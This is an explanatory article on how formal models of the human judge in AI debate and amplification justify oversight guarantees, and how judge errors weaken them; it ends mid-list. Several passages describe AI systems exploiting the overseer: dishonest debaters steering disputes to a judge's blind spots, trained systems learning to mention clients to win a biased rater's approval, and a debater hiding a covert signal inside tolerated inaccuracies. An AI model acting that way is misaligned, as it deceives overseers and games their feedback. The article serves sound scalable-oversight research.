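# Formal models of the human judge in debate and amplification, and how their guarantees weaken when the judge errs

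## Debate, amplification and what their guarantees promise

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Both break a large question into small ones and rely on a person to answer them. Researchers have proved theorems about when such methods reach correct verdicts, but the theorems replace the person with a mathematical model, such as a computer program that never errs, a black box that returns answers, or a chooser who picks the better option more often than not. A real judge gets tired, misreads figures and holds mistaken beliefs. How far the theorems apply to a real judge depends on what the modeled judge does and which mistakes it can make.

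### Answers that nobody has time to check

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings. A person rates the system's work, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying an expert to read the whole contract to produce one training label is far too expensive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that hands in a finished social-science study. The agent may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and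 kept the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to judge the study directly.

This problem is usually called scalable oversight. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite the human judges' limited skill and time.

An invented case shows how debate and amplification work. An AI system has reviewed a company's expense claims for the year and written a 1,024-line report. Each line gives the amount of one claim, copied from a receipt, and marks the claim "reasonable" or "unreasonable". According to the headline, the unreasonable claims add up to €41,300. The company's owner has time to look at only one line and one receipt.

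Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge names a winner; one side's gain is the other's loss. In the expense case, Alice defends the €41,300 and Bob disputes it. Alice has to give one total for the first 512 lines and another for the last 512. If her headline figure is wrong and the two totals still add up to it, at least one of them is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again. After ten splits they disagree about a single line, Alice produces the receipt, and the owner rules. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle a dispute about how many primes lie below a large number. The owner sees only one path through the full tree of subtotals behind the headline figure,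 and that path is good evidence only if both debaters choose their moves well. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. It also requires genuine evidence at the end of the path, because checking a receipt would be worthless if Alice could forge it. Given a flawless judge and debaters with unlimited computing power, debate can settle a very large class of problems, known as PSPACE.

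Amplification has no opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which, to answer the question about the total, the owner asks one copy of the AI system about the first 512 lines and another about the last 512, then adds the answers. The system then trains to predict the owner's combined answer directly. At the start it answers at random, so only questions that the owner can settle alone, such as those about a single line, get sensible answers. Once the system has learned those, questions about two lines start to get correct answers, then questions about four, and so on. The owner never reads the whole report. If all goes well, the resulting model behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of the owner, arranged in a tree.

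Both papers had already replaced the human with something simpler in their quantitative experiments. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge, and Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm to split questions and combine the answers.

### Completeness and soundness

The theorems about debate come in a form that computer scientists developed for interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier here is the procedure that reads the debate, consults the human where it must, and accepts or rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two probabilities, c and s, with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, and require the following of a protocol:

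- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and Alice plays the prescribed honest strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false and Bob plays the prescribed honest strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

Completeness and soundness each assume an honest debater, so neither applies if Alice lies and Bob plays along. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, regard this as a strong assumption, since oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the AI systems is trustworthy. Proponents of debate answer that a debater who gains from exposing the other has a reason to do it. That is a claim about what training produces, which completeness and soundness do not establish.

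If the owner never errs, the expense debate has c = 1 and s = 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem for a human whose answers vary at random has only c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and a verifier that may accept two false claims in five sounds close to useless.

The verifier can become more reliable by running the whole debate n times and going with the majority. If a true claim wins each run with probability exactly 3/5, independently of the other runs, then a direct binomial calculation (an illustration, not part of the theorem) gives it a majority about 75% of the time for n = 11 and about 98% of the time for n = 101. By symmetry, a false claim that wins each run with probability 2/5 wins a majority of 101 runs only about 2% of the time. The expected number of acceptances differs between true and false claims by at least (c − s)n, while the random scatter around each expectation grows only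 like the square root of n, so the two cases hardly overlap when n is large. The number of runs needed for a given reliability therefore grows like 1/(c − s)², which means that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. This is why theorists are content with any fixed gap between c and s.

The calculation leans heavily on the word "independently". If the same slip decides every run, 101 runs are worth no more than one.

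### Three jobs for one person

When the owner rules on a line of the report, a single click can determine what counts as reasonable, record whether the amount matches the receipt and, during training, supply the reward. Papers on debate and amplification use the word "human" for all three roles, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

One of the judge's jobs is **defining the correct answer**. No receipt shows whether a €180 dinner for two was reasonable, so the owner's opinion has to settle it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this into their model by defining a claim as true if a certain long computation, which consults the human at many points, would output "yes". If the owner approves every restaurant bill under €200, those bills are reasonable by definition, so an honest Alice has to leave them out of her total, and c and s do not change. The judge can be wrong only by some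 standard outside the model, such as what the owner would conclude after a week's thought. Buhl and colleagues separate two claims in their safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. The first is that debate gives roughly the same outputs as an impractical process that would put every possible argument before simulated human judges. The second is that this process mostly arrives at the truth. Theorems about debate support only the first claim, and a biased judge weakens the second. Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, also has no outside measure of a good answer, because the goal is implicit in how the person combines the sub-answers.

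A human who **carries out a check** can get a fact wrong. For example, the owner might read €180 as €130 when comparing a line with its receipt. Such errors directly weaken the guarantee. If the debate is otherwise flawless and a slip reverses the owner's ruling with probability e, whichever line comes up, then c falls from 1 to 1 − e and s rises from 0 to e. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the human this checking role, though its reviewer questions a single language model instead of watching two of them argue. In one example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its J requirements at random. This exposes a bad schedule with probability at least 1/J, provided the organiser compares the entries correctly. The paper explicitly contrasts this role with the one in earlier proofs about debate,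 which treat human judgments as defining what is correct and leave the verifying to an algorithm.

**Supplying the reward** gives the owner's mistakes a lasting effect, because the ruling on this year's report changes how the system writes the next one. If the owner tends to approve any expense that mentions a client, a system trained on the owner's rulings will learn to mention clients, including on lines where no client was present. The owner then errs on a larger share of lines, even though the owner's way of judging has not changed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally that, in AI systems that do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels after hearing a debate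 than after hearing a single advocate or seeing only the answer.

In the image experiment of Irving and colleagues, the judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, its errors were scattered over many pairs of digits. When two debaters searched for the pixels that best supported their case, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. The debaters were untrained, so searching against a fixed judge was enough to find its weak spots. Debate made the judge's errors more predictable, but its accuracy still rose from 59.4% to 88.9% because the honest debater was searching too.

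### Random and systematic error

A random error occurs independently each time someone asks the question, so asking again and taking the majority answer helps. An owner who has a 10% chance of misreading any given figure on each reading makes random errors. Taking the majority of three independent readings cuts the chance of error from 10% to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A judge with a systematic error makes the same mistake each time the same question, or the same way of presenting it, comes up. Suppose line 618 rests on a receipt from a German hotel, which writes twelve hundred and fifty euros as "1.250", and the owner always reads this as one euro and twenty-five cents. The owner is right about the other 1,023 of the 1,024 lines, or 99.9% of them. Yet even when the report is correct, a dishonest Bob can use his ten choices to steer every debate to line 618, where the owner will rule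 against Alice. Completeness for that report drops to zero, and a majority over 101 debates does not restore it. The owner's high average accuracy doesn't help, because the debaters decide which line the owner sees.

Independence alone does not make errors harmless either. If the owner reads a certain kind of receipt correctly only 45% of the time, independently on each reading, the majority of 101 readings is wrong about 84% of the time. Taking the majority of many readings recovers the answer the owner gives most often. When that answer is wrong, the owner's tendency to give it is a systematic error, however noisy the individual readings look.

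Asking other people helps only if they do not share the mistake. A colleague from Munich, for example, would correct line 618 at once. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges to counter belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. But according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's agenda, human biases are "highly correlated across time and across different judges", so a vote helps much less than the binomial arithmetic implies.

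The split also matters for training, where Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out and worry only about systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, models the human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. A procedure can overcome random errors by drawing enough samples from that distribution, but where the human is systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions, such as what the company's bank statement shows for the night at the hotel.

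Formal models of the judge differ in the job they give the human and in the errors they allow. In the original debate theorem, the judge is an error-free program. Zhang and colleagues model a person who carries out checks and sometimes gets them wrong, at a rate with a known upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a model in which the human defines the correct answer and may respond at random. They list as an open problem what happens when the human's answers are simply wrong on some questions.

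## The judge who never errs

Theorists have modeled the error-free judge in two ways. Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm that answers every small question correctly, so their theorem stops applying when a real person answers one wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the person with a black box and count whatever it returns as correct. Their theorem still applies when the person is wrong, but the mistake carries over into the verdict.

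### An algorithm as the judge

In Irving and colleagues' model, the judge is a function H that takes a question and the debate about it as input, runs in polynomial time, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Theorists use it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The debaters have unlimited computing power.

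Which questions H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make before H rules. With none, H has to answer the question q alone, which limits it to the class P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement x, H only has to check it, as one checks a completed sudoku, and the class becomes NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice wins when there is some x for which H rules in her favor whatever Bob replies, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. Irving and colleagues match P with supervised learning, where people supply the answers, and NP with reinforcement learning, where people judge answers they could not have produced. They match the classes above NP with games between two systems.

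If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, such a computation may run for exponentially many steps. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, if its state at any moment has a short description.

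The theorem, usually written DEBATE = PSPACE, is that for every problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a polynomially long debate gives the right answer. The possible debates about q form a tree. The question is the root, each possible statement is a branch, and each finished debate is a leaf, which H marks as a win for Alice or Bob. Working from the leaves up to the root gives the winner under optimal play. When Alice speaks next, she wins if at least one branch leads to a win for her, and when Bob speaks next, she wins only if every branch does. The outcome at the root is the value of the formula with its alternating "there exists" and "for all". By a textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, with a suitable H at the end.

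The judge does not need to see this whole tree. If the root is a win for Alice, she picks a winning branch at each of her turns, and no reply from Bob can take her out of a winning position, so the debate ends at a leaf that H judges a win for her. A debate of 100 yes-or-no statements has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and H examines only one. Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether an opening move was good, but can watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score.

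The equality also means that debate with such a judge cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find the winner by exploring the tree one path at a time, storing only the current path and a few notes about each position on it. This takes a very long time but little memory. Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, a model of computation that alternates between "there exists" and "for all" in the same way.

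The theorem lets its user choose the judge, H, to suit the problem. In the debate about counting primes, H has to add, subtract and test one number for primality, so the user picks an H that does this correctly. Nobody can pick a person's H this way, because a human judge already has some way of turning debates into rulings. Perfect debaters will answer the question defined by that way of ruling, which may not be the question anyone meant to ask.

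Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and are hopeful about how far it extends to people. They infer that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they treat whether humans are above that threshold as the open question. The proof covers only a judge who marks every leaf correctly, and it doesn't quantify how much a person can err before the guarantee fails.

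Small questions can also require less knowledge than they seem to. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field unknown to the judge. Alice says that a lemma on page 1,729 is false, and the debaters narrow the dispute down to a single inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see whether the conclusion follows from the three premises. The debaters would have to settle whether the premises are true in the same way.

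### A black box as the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues separate the judgment from the algorithm. Their model has a set of instructions M, which works like an ordinary computer program except that at certain steps it can write down a question z and receive an answer O(z), either 0 or 1, in the next step. M can use the answer but has no access to how it came about. The black box O is called an oracle. It represents human judgment, together with other outside information such as search results or sensor readings. In the simplest version, O always gives the same answer to the same question. (Answers that vary at random need a different protocol.)

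In the expense case, M might read: "Start with a total of zero. For each line, ask the owner whether the expense was reasonable. If the answer is no, add the amount to the total." O gives the owner's answers, and carrying out M in full takes 1,024 of them. The claim that the unreasonable expenses add up to €41,300 is defined as true if M ends at €41,300 when O answers its questions.

Both debaters and the verifier have access to O. In practice, a person answers the verifier's questions, while the debaters use what they learned in training to predict what the person would say, so only the verifier's questions take human time. The debaters' predictions have to be correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems. They leave open whether debaters with an approximately correct copy of O would be enough.

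In return, they require much less computing power of the debaters than Irving and colleagues do. An honest debater in the older model may have to search the whole tree. In the newer one, honest debaters need only slightly more time than it takes to carry out M, and they win even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. But the newer model covers a smaller class of problems, because M has to finish in polynomial time. Debate can therefore settle only questions that a person could in principle have settled by going through every step.

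**The midpoint protocol** halves the run of M, much as the earlier expense debate halved the report, and suits instructions that need little memory. Suppose the true total is €40,900 and Alice claims €41,300. She first has to state everything M would have in memory halfway through, which here is a line number and a running total. If she correctly states a total of €20,150 after line 512, the first half of her story is true. The second half must be false, because it starts from a correct total and ends at a wrong one. Bob has carried out M himself, so he knows to pick the second half. Alice then has to state the total after line 768, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step remains, Alice's claim that line 700 raised the total from €28,000 to €28,400. The verifier asks the owner about line 700, a €400 flight. The owner finds it reasonable, so the total should not have changed, and Alice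 loses.

The same reasoning works for any M. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half of the computation she describes is false whatever midpoint she states, and an honest Bob can move the dispute into a false half. If her claim is true, she states the true midpoints, so both halves are true and it doesn't matter which one Bob picks. A computation of T steps takes about log₂ T rounds, or about 20 for a million steps. At the end, the verifier checks one step, which contains at most one question to the human. If the oracle always gives the same answers, the result doesn't depend on chance, so completeness is c = 1 and soundness is s = 0.

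Memory is the weak point, because the verifier has to read every midpoint that Alice states, and each one is a full copy of M's memory. This is fine when M only keeps a running total, but it is a problem when the instructions require M to store a long contract while checking each clause.

The cross-examination protocol removes this burden. Alice writes out the entire run of M, including every answer she says the human would give. Bob names one step he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads those entries and checks that one step. If the claim is false, the transcript must contain a wrong step, because a transcript with every step correct would match the real run and end in "no". Bob finds the wrong step by running M himself and comparing his run with Alice's transcript.

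This works only if Alice cannot revise her transcript after Bob has spoken. Otherwise she would change the earlier entries until the step in question looked right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the verifier and the debaters question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another. A copy asked for entry 5,210 is not told what other copies have said or which step is in dispute. For a language model, removing the earlier messages from its context is enough. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests how much commitment helps the judge. The judge reached its 88.9% accuracy when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that the lie could change during the game.

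### Why one human answer can be enough

The owner has to give 1,024 answers to find the total but only one to refute a false total, provided that someone who knows where the mistake is points to it. One answer is also enough for a report with a million lines, because additional lines add work only for the debaters. Every step of M is small and contains at most one question, and a false transcript has at least one step that fails by itself, so nobody has to weigh one part of the transcript against another. The oracle's answers never vary, so nobody has to ask the same question twice.

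Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to tasks where the AI system must produce the solution. In the contract case, Alice supplies a draft contract and an argument that it does what the client wants. M is now a procedure for checking the argument, and the debate is about whether the argument would pass. The number of human answers is again constant. The argument may be long, but a person must be able to check all of it, given enough time and a polynomial number of questions.

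Their most detailed example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions have four steps: search the literature, leave out every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for O. Alice carries out the whole review and justifies each decision, and Bob objects to the decision he thinks is wrong, so the human considers one study instead of the whole literature.

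Even one human answer requires some reading, because Bob has to name a step, and naming one out of a million takes 20 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to read, from the input and the debate together, in a protocol where the honest debater can always force the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

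If a circuit of s logic gates can solve a problem, the verifier needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The verifier then reads the output Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which adds three bits. For a circuit of a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

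The verifier cannot do much better. A verifier who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions: one for the first bit, at most two for the second, at most four for the third, and so on. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input and 2^ℓ is smaller than n, the verifier never reads some input bit in any debate. For some input, flipping that bit would change the right answer but not the verdict. So ℓ must be at least about log₂ n. A verifier who picks positions at random and tolerates an error rate of one in three still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

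The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short piece of fixed advice for each input length. For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge would in practice read around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. To make this possible, Alice follows the debate with a list of every step by which the judge's algorithm, H, would reach its ruling, and Bob points to a step he says is false. The judge then checks only that step instead of working through the whole debate.

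This trick works only if Alice can write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate. Nobody can do that for the owner's sense of what a reasonable dinner costs. The paper lists oracles for human values among its open problems, so the 20-bit figure applies only to the algorithmic judge. For a black-box judge, the result to rely on is that the judge needs to give only a constant number of answers. For each answer, the person must read a whole question, which may be a paragraph or a study.

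### Proofs that do not depend on who answers

Both of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols would work just as well with a stricter owner, a committee, or a prepared list of answers in the owner's place. Complexity theorists say that such a result relativises, meaning that it holds whatever oracle everyone involved can query. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises too, because H can query O at a leaf and the argument about the tree does not depend on what happens inside H.

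Relativisation matters because a person isn't available as a program. We can ask the owner questions, but we can't write down the formula that turns receipts into answers, so a proof that needs the formula is useless for human oversight. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of UK AISI's alignment team that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is another reason to want guarantees that hold for any black box.

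The requirement rules out some of the most powerful tools in the field. One is the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a polynomial-time verifier can solve any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted prover. If the theorem held with a human in the loop, debate would not need Bob as a second debater.

Its proof turns logic into arithmetic. "Yes" becomes 1, "no" becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they are also defined for other numbers, such as 17, and the verifier uses this to catch lies. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so if the prover describes a false one, asking about a random point almost always exposes it. The method breaks down when M consults the owner, because the verifier would need the owner's answer to a question in which some digits are 17,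 and the owner's answers are defined only for strings of zeros and ones.

The PCP theorem states that any efficiently checkable proof can be rewritten so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of noticing an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both this theorem and IP = PSPACE, and not only their proofs, fail once the computation may consult a black box, or oracle. For an oracle chosen at random, interactive proofs with a single prover fall short of PSPACE with probability one. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE holds again if everyone also gets a polynomial that extends the oracle beyond 0 and 1 to values like 17, but human judges don't come with such a polynomial.

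A cleverer single-prover method might still have existed, perhaps one that only has to resist liars with limited computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) ruled this out for computations in general. The paper considers computations of t steps that consult a random oracle, and protocols in which one prover tries to convince a verifier of the result. It proves that for some of these computations, the number of questions the verifier puts to the oracle cannot grow more slowly than t, even with several rounds of interaction. The verifier therefore can't save more than a constant factor over doing the whole job alone.

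The idea behind the proof also applies to the expense report. Suppose a dishonest system claims that the number of unreasonable lines is even when it is odd. The system picks one line at random, say line 331, and behaves exactly as an honest system would if the owner's answer about that line were the opposite. In that imagined case the claim would be true, so the honest system would convince the verifier. The real verifier can notice a difference only by asking the owner about line 331. If it asks about 50 of the 1,024 lines, it has about a 5% chance of including that one. These figures are an illustration; Barbara and colleagues prove the general statement. With a second debater, Bob, the verifier needs only one question because Bob tells it which line to ask about.

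So with a black-box judge, no verifier strategy can replace the opponent, at least for claims that depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this result for computations that tolerate some wrong answers, and they consider debate's assumptions unrealistic: both systems must have the right incentives and be equally capable, and one must be truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems require less than equal ability. Their honest debater must be able to carry out M and predict the human's answers, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The other two conditions do apply to these theorems.

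### Agreeing with the human and being right

The oracle model gives a perfect guarantee, with c = 1 and s = 0, of something that is not quite truth. Getting from the guarantee to a true conclusion takes four premises:

1. A claim counts as true if the instructions M, carried out with the human's answers O, end in "yes".
2. Whatever O is, the verifier accepts every claim that counts as true if Alice plays honestly, and rejects every other claim if Bob does.
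3. If M received the right answer to each of its questions, it would arrive at the truth.
4. The human's answers are right, at least wherever a wrong one would change the outcome of M.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues supply the definition in the first premise and prove the second. Together, the premises imply that the verdict agrees with what M would conclude if the human answered all of its questions. This is useful because nobody has time to answer them all. But it doesn't establish that the verdict is correct about caffeine or about how much a company overspent. That also requires good instructions and a human who answers the questions that matter correctly, and no theorem about debate can provide either.

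Suppose the reviewer of the caffeine studies does not consider it a flaw if half of the participants drop out. In several trials, students who slept badly on caffeine left before the exam, and those who stayed did well. Suppose also that caffeine has no effect, but M with this reviewer's answers outputs "caffeine helps". Alice reports this output. Bob knows about the dropouts and objects to the inclusion of one of the trials. The verifier asks the reviewer whether the trial has a clear flaw, the reviewer says no, and Alice wins. This is the outcome the theorem guarantees. Under the protocol, Alice was the honest debater because she reported the reviewer's answers correctly, and Bob was wrong to object.

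The effect of this on completeness and soundness, measured against the truth, follows directly from the definitions, though it is not a published theorem. Let O* be an oracle that answers every question correctly, and suppose that M would reach the truth with O*. Nothing changes for claims on which M gives the same result with O and O*. For a true claim on which the results differ, M with O ends in "no", so a Bob who follows the protocol wins every time and completeness is 0 instead of 1. For a false claim on which they differ, Alice wins every time and the probability of accepting it is 1 instead of 0. Running the debate 101 times makes no difference, since nothing in it is random. No debater has to steer the dispute towards the human's mistake, because the model defines truth by the human's answers, including the mistaken ones.

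The number of claims in this group depends on M. If the claim is that an even number of lines are unreasonable, one wrong answer by the owner reverses the result. But a few wrong answers don't change the result for the claim that most lines are reasonable when 900 of them are.

With an algorithmic judge, by contrast, whether 91 is prime does not depend on H. If H marks 91 as prime, overlooking that it is 7 × 13, then H is the wrong judge for counting primes, and DEBATE = PSPACE has no bearing on the result. The mistake breaks an assumption of the theorem, and someone could in principle discover this by testing the judge on numbers with known factors. In the oracle model, the same mistake breaks no assumption, so a developer could confirm that every condition has been met and still have a system that reliably reports false conclusions for every claim of the affected kind.

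The guarantee is also limited to the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wants both to win and to convey something else to the judge. It uses the version of cross-examination in which Alice estimates how likely the human is to give each answer. The protocol has to tolerate small inaccuracies in her estimates, and she can use this tolerance to send a signal. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With fixed instructions and an oracle that never varies, Alice has no such freedom, because only one correct transcript exists. She regains it when she proposes the solution herself, as with the contract, because many contracts may pass and she chooses which one the client sees.

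### Is careful human judgment good enough?

The best defence of the oracle model is that debate would improve on the feedback developers usually rely on, which is a person's quick opinion of a finished piece of work. If the debaters play as they should, debate gives the result of a far more careful procedure, in which the person examines every step, and it can be wrong only where that procedure would also be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the case with laws and contracts, whose meaning ultimately depends on human judgment, in the worst case that of a judge in an actual court. For such questions, it is hard to say what being right would mean other than agreeing with careful human judgment.

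The defence is weaker for questions of fact, since whether caffeine improves exam results does not depend on what a reviewer thinks. But M can contain safeguards. It can have the reviewer read the strongest objection to each study before answering, put the same question in three different ways, or ask ten other experts and go with the majority. O can include bank statements and measurements as well as opinions. These additions make M longer, so the debaters need more computing time, but the verifier still checks only one step. A procedure that consults ten experts on every study in the literature needs no more human answers during the debate than one that consults a single reviewer. The oracle model therefore lets people specify a much more careful process than they could carry out, which seems to be an underrated advantage.

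Someone still has to think of the safeguards, and they help only against mistakes that a different question would reveal. If all ten experts learned from the same textbook that drop-outs don't matter, asking all of them doesn't help. The instructions are also sometimes very sparse. In the version of the caffeine example where Alice writes the plan herself, M consists of checking that every step of the plan and its justification is "clearly correct" and then carrying out the plan, so almost everything depends on what the human finds clearly correct.

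Calling the result human reflection is also an overstatement. A person who thinks about a problem for a month remembers what seemed odd earlier and may come to doubt an opinion held for years. The oracle answers each short question with no memory of the others. M can copy earlier findings into later questions, but only if its instructions provide for that. M's conclusion from ten thousand separate answers may differ from the one the same person would reach after reading everything, and nobody has shown which is more often right.

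Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that developers usually train a model to imitate human ratings from a limited number of examples, then use it in place of people. If such a model answers the verifier's questions, then the oracle O is the model. The theorem still holds, but the debate's verdict will follow from the model's answers rather than from people's.

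## The judge whose answers are random

If the human judge is modelled as a black box that always answers a question the same way, one answer from the judge can expose a false claim with certainty. But people's answers vary. An owner may call a €180 dinner for two reasonable on Monday and excessive on Friday, and ten owners will rarely all agree. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented their work at a machine-learning conference, they listed noisy human judgment first among the challenges for the older theory of debate. Their main theorem covers a judge whose answers vary at random.

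### A fixed chance of "yes"

This model treats the judge as a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with a fixed probability instead of always giving the same answer. Each answer is drawn independently of all earlier ones, including earlier answers to the same question. If the question about the dinner has a 70% probability of "yes", asking it 100 times will produce about 70 yeses.

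The independence assumption suits a large pool of raters who each answer once better than it suits a single owner, because the owner remembers earlier answers.

The meaning of "true" also has to change, because the instructions M can now end in "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a claim as true if M ends in "yes" with probability above 2/3, and as false if that probability is below 1/3. Suppose M consists of asking the judge once whether the dinner was reasonable and outputting the answer. If the judge says "yes" 70% of the time, the claim that the dinner was reasonable is true. If the judge says "yes" 60% of the time, the claim is neither true nor false, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

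Random answers also break the earlier cross-examination protocol, in which Bob points to a wrong entry in Alice's transcript. Suppose Alice writes that the owner called the dinner unreasonable. The owner would do so 30% of the time, so Bob cannot show that the entry is wrong. Alice could therefore pick the rarer answer on every line where it helps her, and no single entry would reveal it. In the new protocol, she must state probabilities and no longer chooses the answers.

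### Small shifts that add up

Stated probabilities can only be checked approximately, and small inaccuracies can accumulate. Suppose M asks the owner whether each of the 1,024 lines of the expense report looks fraudulent, and concludes that the report contains fraud if the owner says yes at least once. The report is honest and the owner would never say yes, so M never finds fraud. Alice, who claims that there is fraud, states that the probability of a yes is 0.1% for each line instead of 0. If the answers are drawn with her probabilities, M concludes that there is fraud with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

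Each of her figures is nearly right, so if Bob objects to one, the verifier has to distinguish 0.1% from 0. Asking the judge 500 times would not be enough, because a judge who says yes 0.1% of the time would still give 500 noes in a row about 61% of the time. Near 50% the task is even harder, and distinguishing 50.1% from 50% takes on the order of a million answers. In general, shifts of about 1/T in each of T steps can change the verdict, and detecting one of them can take far more human answers than carrying out M in full.

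Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the instructions. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

max over x of |P[M accepts x with O] − P[M accepts x with O′]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|.

Here x is a claim and z is a question to the human. If each answer probability changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that M accepts changes by less than K percentage points.

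Every M with T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T. Suppose we run M with each oracle, using the same random numbers to draw the answers. If the probabilities differ by at most δ, each pair of answers disagrees with probability at most δ, so the chance of any disagreement during the run is at most Tδ. The search for a fraudulent line comes close to this limit, with K = 1,024. M could instead pick one line at random, query the oracle on whether it is reasonable and output the answer. Its chance of accepting is then the average of the 1,024 probabilities, which changes by at most δ if each probability does, so any K above 1 is enough.

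K depends on the judge as well as on the instructions. Suppose M asks about every line and accepts if more than half of the answers are "reasonable". If each answer is close to a coin toss, K is about 25, because a small lean in every answer tips the majority. If the owner approves each line with probability 90%, K is only about 2.3. (These values come from the binomial distribution, not from the paper.)

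Chen and colleagues set a related condition for proofs with a single prover, requiring the output to stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy also lowers K. If M queries the oracle three times about each line and uses the majority answer, K for the fraud search falls from 1,024 to about 35, again by direct calculation.

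### The debate, step by step

Alice claims that M accepts with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes it. Both know K, and the protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. The debate then goes through the run of M one entry at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on. If the entry is a human answer, this is the chance that the human says yes. For an ordinary step, such as an addition, the correct figure is 0 or 1.
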